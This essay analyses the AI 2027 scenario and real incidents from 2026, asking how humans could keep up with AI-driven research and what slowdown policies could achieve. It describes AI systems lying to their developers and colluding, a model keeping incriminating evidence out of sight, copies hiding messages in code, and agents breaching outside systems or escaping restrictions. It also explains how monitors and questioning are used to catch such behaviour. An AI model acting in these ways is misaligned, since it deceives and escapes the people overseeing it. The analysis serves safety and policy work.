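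In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain investigates Agent-4 before shutting it down. It first locks the shared memory, which forces half a million copies to communicate through English messages that weaker models can read. The alignment team then isolates versions of Agent-4 frozen one week and two weeks earlier and asks each the same questions about its research. The versions can't agree on a story, so they tell contradictory lies. These contradictions and a new lie detector give OpenBrain's leaders enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

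Locking the memory is easier to justify on weak evidence than a shutdown, because it doesn't halt the research and OpenBrain can reverse it. The lock also makes it harder for the copies to coordinate while people investigate. Freezing old versions solves a different problem by giving investigators a model that doesn't change during a two-week inquiry.

### Why a two-month lead makes delay look expensive

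In August, DeepCent's AIs give it a research multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June. If DeepCent stayed two months behind on the same path, each week that OpenBrain paused would shorten its lead by a week, and a four-week pause for testing would use up nearly half of it. The loss sounds even worse when measured in research, because at multipliers of 25 to 50, OpenBrain makes four to eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in two months.

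DeepCent has only about half of OpenBrain's computing power, though, and *AI 2027* expects new export restrictions to widen the gap. A short stop should therefore reduce OpenBrain's lead by less than this calculation suggests. After a two-week stop, OpenBrain would still be more than six weeks ahead. The safety team's request is harder to accept because it sets no fixed length for the stop, which would last until the team has worked out what is going on.

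In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has lost its lead by December, about two months after the vote. But by then it has gone well beyond pausing for tests and replaced Agent-4 with a less capable model.

The same objection comes up in real debates. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes sceptics who think a slowdown agreement with China would need futuristic technology to prevent cheating. It argues that both countries could instead give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. These auditors would also be familiar with the companies' work before a crisis began, whereas in the scenario hardly anyone outside OpenBrain is familiar with its work in October.

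OpenBrain has a good reason for secrecy, because Chinese spies have already stolen one model and the government doesn't catch the last of them until August. But the secrecy means that most people who might have slowed the company learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper. America's closest intelligence allies receive limited access to Agent-3 in August and discover in October that it is obsolete. OpenBrain releases the smaller Agent-3-mini in July after giving outside evaluators one week with it, even though their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous.

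Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect Congress or the courts to stop OpenBrain, which they consider too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Secrecy makes the slowness worse, because an evaluator who first hears of Agent-4 in October has to learn how it works before testing a suspicion, while one who already knew the model could start the day the suspicion arose.

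### How long real incidents took

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how a delay can build up. On 18 June, during an internal test, an agent running on an unreleased model was researching public spending on medicines. It found a way into non-public parts of a statistics site run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

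OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The table totals the delays and shows how much algorithmic progress OpenBrain would make in the same time.

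| Stage | Days | Progress at a multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| From breach to discovery | 54 | 7.4 years |
| From discovery to the email | 30 | 4.1 years |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | 1.2 years |
| Total | 93 | 12.7 years |

More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. Its security team found the breach by searching the records of billions of agent runs. The search has since grown. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI spends over US$500,000 a day on the review and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

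Kwon said OpenAI waited the next 30 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Waiting didn't produce a complete account. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but a later company statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. OpenBrain's leaders also delay acting because their evidence is incomplete.

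The Australian government added to the delay. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked only once a day and that tended to attract hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the message. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the site offline that evening, so the site had remained exposed for almost three months after the breach.

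Other incidents took even longer to become public. In October 2025, an OpenAI model couldn't find a source, so it uploaded a file to the internet to cite instead. In April 2026, an agent shared files with other agents by putting them on the public internet. OpenAI disclosed both incidents in September 2026, about eleven months after the first and five months after the second. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

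Hugging Face was much quicker, disclosing the July attack three days after it ended, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A victim that notices an intrusion doesn't have to wait for the AI company to search its records. But nobody outside OpenBrain can notice what Agent-4 is doing, because the harm happens inside the company.

### Deadlines in company rules and in law

Six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a set of voluntary rules for disclosing incidents. It had often waited until it could describe several cases together. It now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

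The complex cases include those that affect other organisations. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been one, according to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. The most serious incidents can therefore take the longest to become public, for good reasons, since they take longer to investigate and publishing details of an open security hole would help attackers. But a company can still warn the victim privately at once, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI has now introduced immediate notification.

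Legal deadlines are firmer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice specifies two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028.

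| Rule | Deadline or interval | Progress at a multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 7 weeks |
| New York | 72 hours | 5 months |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 8 months |
| OpenAI, straightforward cases | 6 business days | about 1 year |
| California, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 2 years |
| California, summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | 3 months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | 12.5 years |
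| Illinois, audits | 1 year | 50 years |

The legal deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company learns of it, so they wouldn't have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 14 August, 57 days after it happened. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have had until 26 August.

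California's deadline might not have applied even if the breach had happened there. The state's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Agent-4's behaviour fits the deception provision much better than the Medicare breach does. But OpenBrain's leaders don't accept that the evidence shows deception, so they could argue that they haven't discovered an incident and the 15 days haven't begun. A deadline that started with a reasonable suspicion would be harder to avoid.

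### Decisions people can make in advance

People can act faster if they have already agreed how to respond to a given result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of any model that reaches its High capability threshold before deploying it. At the Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this as one reason for urgently strengthening monitoring and containment, so the company acted before it had confirmation. But people still have to judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and they could argue about either question for weeks.

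OpenBrain has a plan of this kind too. In August, it agrees with government officials on an emergency shutdown system for any datacentre where someone detects something suspicious. A month later, its researchers detect several suspicious things, but the September and October chapters don't mention anyone using the system. The intelligence agencies had mostly worried about an AI escaping and joining a foreign adversary, while Agent-4 stays where it is and does its work. A shutdown system saves little time if people still have to debate whether the evidence justifies using it.

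Governments can also prepare legal powers. According to MINT Research (2026), members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills in July 2026 that would provide emergency authority over leading AI companies. According to the press release for one bill, the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends policies that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research turned out less dangerous than feared. A staffed emergency contact for AI companies would meet that test, because an agency like Services Australia could also use it for ordinary security reports.

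OpenBrain could plan many practical steps before a crisis, including when to freeze model versions, lock the shared memory, hand its cybersecurity to an older model and call in outside evaluators. No rule written in August could settle how to respond to DeepCent in October, but these steps would give the committee more time to think about it.

Some steps could be automatic, and the amount of work lost to false alarms would then depend on how much each alarm stops. A monitor that raised 45,000 false alarms a day would keep OpenBrain permanently shut if every alarm stopped the whole company. If each one paused only the copy that triggered it, for one hour, OpenBrain would lose 45,000 of the 7.2 million hours that 300,000 copies run each day, or 0.6%.

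Pausing copies would slow research far more if each one had to wait for a person. If 200 people investigated 2,000 alarms a day between them, the queue would grow by 43,000 copies a day, and every copy would be waiting after a week. Another AI system would have to clear most of the alarms, which brings back the problem of trusting the monitor.

A company-wide stop needs stronger evidence. Suppose OpenBrain runs three independent tests on Agent-4. Each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month and a 60% chance of detecting the problem if Agent-4 is working against the company.

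| Alarms needed for a company-wide stop | Chance of a false stop in a month | Chance of catching a real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14% | 94% |
| At least two | 0.7% | 65% |
| All three | 0.01% | 22% |

If each stop lasted two weeks and OpenBrain acted on any single alarm, it would lose an average of two days a month to false stops. With a two-month lead, it could lose that much time and stay ahead, at least for a while. If it waited for all three alarms, it would almost never stop by mistake, but it would miss nearly four out of five real problems. Tests of the same model would probably share some of their errors, so the rules would differ less in practice.

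A model that knows the rules can also try to avoid triggering them. In the race ending, Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop and makes sure none appears. OpenBrain could keep some of its tests secret from the models, but that would be difficult while Agent-4 runs the company's security.

The rules also have to specify what would end a stop. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders relax when quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, but a model could also make them disappear by hiding its intentions better. OpenBrain could instead agree beforehand to keep Agent-4 out of use until researchers had explained what caused the warning signs.

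## Slowing the research to a pace people can supervise

Deciding in advance how to respond to a warning can save a committee days or weeks, but slowing the research gives people more time for everything, including reading and testing. *AI 2027* splits into its two endings over whether to slow down.

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. In the slowdown ending, it eventually replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 gives OpenBrain a research multiplier of 20, compared with the 70 it had reached with Agent-4.

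| Date in the slowdown ending | Model | Research multiplier | Algorithmic progress in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 70 | 16 months |
| November 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 | nearly 5 months |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about 70 | 16 months |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | nearly 4 years |

The figure for Safer-2 is an inference from *AI 2027*, which says only that the model roughly matches Agent-4's performance in October.

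A multiplier of 20 is slow compared with Agent-4's pace, but it is still twice the multiplier of June, when most of OpenBrain's staff could no longer contribute usefully. OpenBrain enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because people working without it would have little chance of keeping up. Within about three months, research is as fast as it was before the vote. The better outcome therefore depends mostly on people being able to read the new models' reasoning, and on the methods working the first time.

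The scenario has an appendix titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried to write an ending that would still turn out well if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but couldn't find a realistic way for governments to agree to a longer slowdown. In the published ending, OpenBrain can't be very confident that its models are aligned, and Lifland still considers the pace uncomfortably fast.

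### What pace would be slow enough

A speed limit for research can be calculated from two numbers. One is how long a review takes, from the moment something changes to the moment people could stop it. The other is how much progress they are willing to let happen before the review is finished:

highest multiplier = tolerated progress / review time

| Time a review takes | Limit if people tolerate 1 month's worth of progress | 3 months' worth | 1 year's worth |
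|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 | 91 | 365 |
| 1 week | 4.3 | 13 | 52 |
| 2 weeks | 2.2 | 6.5 | 26 |
| 1 month | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 months | 0.33 | 1 | 4 |

A limit below 1 means that research would have to go more slowly than it would without any AI.

Three months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress is a reasonable amount to tolerate during a review, because about half a year's worth separates Agent-2 from Agent-3. A two-week review would then limit the multiplier to 6.5, which OpenBrain passes between March and June 2027. At Safer-1's multiplier of 20, people would have to finish each review in four and a half days. If they took two weeks, OpenBrain would make about nine months' worth of progress.

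The formula assumes that reviewers can start on each change as soon as it appears. If they can review only four weeks' worth of progress each week, a multiplier of 6.5 would add two and a half weeks' worth to the backlog every week. The limit on the multiplier would then be 4, however quickly they finished any single review.

OpenBrain could also work in bursts. At a multiplier of 50, it would make three months' worth of progress in less than two days, then stop for the two-week review. Its average multiplier would be 5.8, slightly below the steady limit of 6.5. Even infinitely fast bursts couldn't raise the average above 6.5. A company that wants to go faster without letting more progress go unreviewed therefore has to shorten the reviews.

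### Three kinds of limit

A government or a group of companies could cap the AI R&D progress multiplier directly, require a pause when a model passes a threshold, or limit the computing power used for automated research. Each option would require different information and different powers.

| Limit | What people have to measure | What they need to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the multiplier | How much faster algorithms improve than they would without AI | Access to research records, and power to cut copies or experiments |
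| Pause at thresholds | What each internal model can do and how good its safeguards are | Tests before internal use, and power to stop training or use |
| Limit on computing power | How many chips the company has and what they are doing | Inspections of datacentres and records of the programs they run |

The cap limits the right quantity, but that quantity is the hardest to measure. METR's estimate from inside Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3, so an inspector with that estimate couldn't tell whether a company had exceeded a limit of 2.

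Measuring the results might be easier. If training costs normally halve every year, a cap of 6.5 times the normal pace would allow them to halve every eight weeks. But the company could find a better method and not disclose it until a later quarter.

Thresholds require less guesswork about speed, but they depend on tests that a model may recognise. They also don't limit the pace between tests. A company with a multiplier of 50 could pass several thresholds in three months, so it would have to test after a set amount of progress. If it tested each time training costs halved, it would test about once a week.

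Chips are easier to count than discoveries, and *AI 2027* points out that major datacentres are hard to miss. But the same chips can switch within a day from serving customers to running AI researchers, so inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for.

The limit might also have to be very strict. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how much researchers depend on chips, a tenfold cut in chips would lower a multiplier of 50 only to 20, and reaching 5 would take a cut of more than 300-fold. By their estimates, cutting the number of copies tenfold would only roughly halve the multiplier.

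Anthropic expects chips to matter more than that. According to Tom's Hardware, the company thinks that once models can fully improve themselves, progress will depend almost entirely on available computing power. A tenfold cut in computing power would then slow research almost tenfold. Because the estimates differ so much, a regulator would have to cut the number of chips, see how much research slowed, and adjust the limit. Limiting chips would not help much if a new method needed very few of them.

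### What the scenario's authors recommend now

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project stresses that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction, and thinks it is plausible enough to aim for.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan centres on a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. People would spend the following decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that AI companies would have to be more transparent and that more companies and countries would share the power.

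The plan would temporarily pause frontier research, but economic growth would still roughly double every year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes the plan as a wish list and a positive vision.

Starting in mid-2026, Plan A would stretch about three and a half years of development into about thirteen and a half, cutting the average pace to roughly a quarter. This is a much bigger change than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where research runs below full speed for three months. Plan A also addresses the difficulty of writing a longer slowdown into *AI 2027*, because the two governments act together before either is close to superintelligence.

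The delay may have to begin sooner than the plan suggests. The project forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, so 2030 seems a late estimate for superintelligence.

### What companies did in 2026

Real companies moved towards slower development during 2026, though in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", Fortune (2026) reports. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier model development, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

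Some people suspected that the call was a business strategy. Scientific American pointed out that it came only days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

Over the summer, both leading companies paused some of their work without any agreement. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses show that a company can stop quickly when something has clearly gone wrong. OpenBrain's decision is harder because its evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous.

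In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down before anything goes wrong in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay links its central phrase to July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Two developments had persuaded him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted companies to take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm it, but he didn't want them to halt training.

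Amodei also said he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or other dangerous behaviour. Current models can teach them a great deal, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for slowing down while models are capable enough to teach researchers something but people can still study them. By the same reasoning, a slowdown that begins when Agent-4 is already running the company comes rather late.

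The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, endorsed the call. But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities wouldn't solve the problem at OpenBrain, which already keeps its best models from the public and uses them for research.

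Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected the idea more bluntly, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### The waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for a law. Three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two limit speed. One would make a company wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the other, the fifth principle, could block a company from training or using a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without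 matching safeguards.

Anthropic will start with a wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and pushed back full internal use of another model. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the training delay. The delay freed staff to work on security, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's systems.

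A waiting period is much easier to check than a multiplier, because inspectors only need to know when a model was finished and what the company used it for. The model also stays the same while they test it. Because the wait has a fixed length, it slows development by a larger proportion as cycles get shorter. If a company built a new model every six months and could do no work on the next one during the wait, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about half. If it built one every two months, the same wait would more than double the cycle.

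During a waiting period, the company could keep using its previous model. If OpenBrain had kept Agent-4 out of its research for 90 days, Agent-3 could have continued at August's multiplier of 25 and made about six years' worth of algorithmic progress. That is half of what Agent-4 would have made at a multiplier of 50, but still far more than people could review. A waiting period prevents each model from immediately speeding up work on the next, and it works best if it starts while the multiplier is still low.

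The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. From June 2027, OpenBrain mostly keeps training its existing models, so it might be unclear when the wait should begin.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay. Six weeks is 6–12% of the extra year or two he had hoped for. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier the same month, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic gives something up by taking these measures, so they are harder to dismiss as publicity, but they are small so far.

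Mowshowitz supports much of the proposal, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he doubts that the requirements for risk reports and tests would have enough force. A company could technically comply and learn nothing. Other critics want to ban the most dangerous systems instead of slowing their arrival. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Under a ban, nobody would have to measure the pace of research, but regulators would have to recognise when a system was about to become superintelligent.

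Congress may be more open to either approach in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses in January and could pass a bill, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may not welcome it.

### If one side slows and the other doesn't

The main objection to all these limits is that a careful company or country would lose to a careless one. Kaplan made this argument about Anthropic's competitors, Trump makes it about China, and in the scenario OpenBrain's executives make it about DeepCent.

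One answer is that a company in the lead has time for some caution. How much time depends on what its rival does. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain has made nearly three years' worth of algorithmic progress in those two months, as its multiplier rose from 10 to 25. If OpenBrain then slowed to 5 and DeepCent stayed at 10, DeepCent would need more than six months to catch up. If DeepCent instead sped up just as OpenBrain had, it would catch up in about two and a half months, only about two weeks later than if OpenBrain had stopped completely.

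A short lead therefore gives the leader little time unless it can also hold its rival back. In the slowdown ending, the American government effectively shuts down the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. American cyberattacks slow OpenBrain's rival, DeepCent, by 25% and later by 40%.

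These measures restore OpenBrain's lead but make the Chinese project more dangerous. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, but can't slow down without falling further behind. It settles for a quick alignment strategy that hardly affects performance, and ends up with a misaligned model.

Amodei prefers to lengthen America's lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to datacentres and protecting models from theft. He thinks a longer lead would let American companies develop their models more carefully. Mowshowitz believes the lead is already larger than Amodei suggests. Tighter controls could provide more time without cyberattacks, but they would put the same pressure on Chinese companies to hurry and could make an agreement harder to reach. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, has already described Amodei's call as an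 attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

Rivals could instead agree to slow down together. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. The first is a reason to include China in a pause, as Plan A does, rather than to reject one. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

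In *AI 2027*, China is behind and wants a deal to pause or slow AI research, but the United States sees no need for one while it is ahead. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause treaty in November, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In the slowdown ending, the two sides have similar models by December, but China fears it will soon fall far behind because OpenBrain has more computing power. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one.

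By then, both countries have been working on technical means of enforcing an agreement. Their engineers think these could work, but neither government is convinced they would guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to be seen to give in, so they do nothing. The United States then requires tamper-resistant location tracking on all chips, which would have helped inspectors check a shared limit if the governments had agreed on one.

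## Making fast research easier to supervise

If governments and companies can't slow the research down, people can still try to make it easier to supervise. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, brings in outside researchers, questions isolated copies and builds a new model whose reasoning people can read. Only building the new model requires OpenBrain to give up Agent-4. OpenBrain could have taken the other three measures in September, while its leaders were still arguing about DeepCent.

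### What OpenBrain changes

Locking the memory disrupts coordination that people can't follow, because the copies have to write to each other in English instead of sharing vectors. Weaker models can then read their messages. The copies also have to keep up the lies they have already told, and many invent new ones to do so. The alignment team uses the lies it catches to train a lie detector.

*AI 2027* doesn't estimate how much this would slow research, but a small experiment offers a hint. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five AI agents work on one problem in parallel and share their results on a forum. Without the forum, the agents' best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%, about a quarter less. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. The forum consisted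 of ordinary text and code, so copies that can still write to each other may lose less than a quarter of their progress, unless Agent-4 depends heavily on its vectors.

The lock works only if the copies have no other private channel. They could hide messages in code that other copies will read, and Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents built their own message board even though the company had meant to isolate them. Each copy would also still reason in neuralese. Still, making it harder for copies to act as a team may be worth some lost performance. In an Anthropic experiment, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

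The outside researchers make up for a shortage of people who can judge safety research. OpenBrain quickly vets several dozen of them, which increases its number of alignment experts from about ten to about 50. The newcomers also disagree with each other more, which reduces groupthink. Adding them doesn't slow research, although each one could leak secrets. With half a million copies of the AI running, there is still only one specialist for every 10,000 copies.

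OpenBrain also has to find these people. *AI 2027* estimates that in 2025, each leading company had between zero and a few dozen researchers thinking about how to align superhuman systems. OpenBrain would therefore have to recruit much of a small field within weeks, and the recruits would have to learn how Agent-4 works before they could question it usefully.

OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 to explain its own research. The team addresses this by questioning frozen versions of Agent-4 separately. At first, they all claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand. They can settle on this without communicating because it is the simplest lie available. They contradict each other only when experts ask about the details.

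Suppose two lying copies invent the same answer to a detailed question 80% of the time. The chance that their stories still match after *k* questions is:

0.8^*k*

If two dishonest copies give consistent answers to each question 80% of the time, the chance that they avoid contradicting each other is 51% after three questions but about 1% after 20. Honest copies make mistakes too. If they agree 98% of the time, about a third of honest pairs would contradict each other at least once in 20 questions. OpenBrain would therefore have to compare the number of contradictions with the number it gets when it asks about research it already understands.

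Questioning a few copies of Agent-4 takes little compute, but it fails if the copies agreed on a detailed story before OpenBrain froze them. It also requires people who know enough to ask good follow-up questions. It works in the scenario partly because Agent-4's discoveries are complicated but not completely beyond human understanding.

Safer-1 slows research more than any other measure, cutting the research multiplier by more than two-thirds. To build it, OpenBrain goes back to an early stage of Agent-2's training and leaves out neuralese, so the new model has to reason in English. OpenBrain also adds a step that rewords this reasoning, which makes it difficult to hide a code in the choice of words. For large tasks, separate copies of the model make, explain and carry out each plan.

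Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trains it in much the same way as Agent-4, but researchers can now see how it is misaligned. They try different training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts and adjust the training until they get Safer-2, which is aligned. For this to work, the reasoning has to reflect what the model is doing, and researchers mustn't train the reasoning to look good. They could do so unintentionally, because if they discard every training method that produces suspicious thoughts, they may end up with one that only teaches the model not to write such thoughts down.

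People also lose this advantage quickly. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and people have to rely on Safer-2 to follow Safer-3's reasoning. By April 2028, AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments for Safer-4, and human researchers can't keep up. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

Readable reasoning would have helped OpenBrain much earlier. *AI 2027* expects that its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in a readable way. OpenBrain might then have discovered Agent-4's plans without questioning isolated copies. It also wouldn't have had to replace its best model during a race. But companies can't count on readable reasoning, since Astra's was already harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

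### Whether AI can speed up oversight too

The AI copies that speed up research can also write tests, read messages and run safety experiments. If they sped up safety work as much as everything else, people wouldn't fall behind. In the slowdown ending, AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding for the new alignment strategy, work that *AI 2027* estimates would take hundreds of top human researchers many years.

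People don't fully trust the AIs, so they still have to read the experiment reports, argue about them and decide what to do. By Amdahl's law, if safety research had to match a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain could leave people only 2% of the work. Better experiments could ease this limit by reducing the number of judgements people have to make, but it is a serious obstacle while people are the only trusted judges.

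*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Important parts of the research are fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so the research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AIs notice. The company would then be confident that its next model was aligned when it wasn't. The paper distinguishes this from failing to find a solution, which the company would at least know about.

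AI already does well on safety problems that are easier to score. For example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak in language models with minimal human help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules.

### An experiment with automated safety researchers

Chen and colleagues tested this approach on ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Their automated researchers were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and they had to fix small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

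For each failure, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others to build on.

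The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a combined score of zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability and kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

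The top method improved the hidden test result for all ten failures. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost all of the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips used for training, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

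The comparison favours the agents because people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. In their view, people would choose the tests, agents would find promising methods and people would refine them.

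Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. The choice of tests mattered more, since agents that worked on only one test made improvements that didn't carry over to others. For the problems in this study, people may therefore contribute most by deciding what to measure.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is closer to OpenBrain's problem, because a weaker model was helping to align a stronger one. But the models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The alignment score also covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5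 was trying to fix.

### Where the automated researchers fall short

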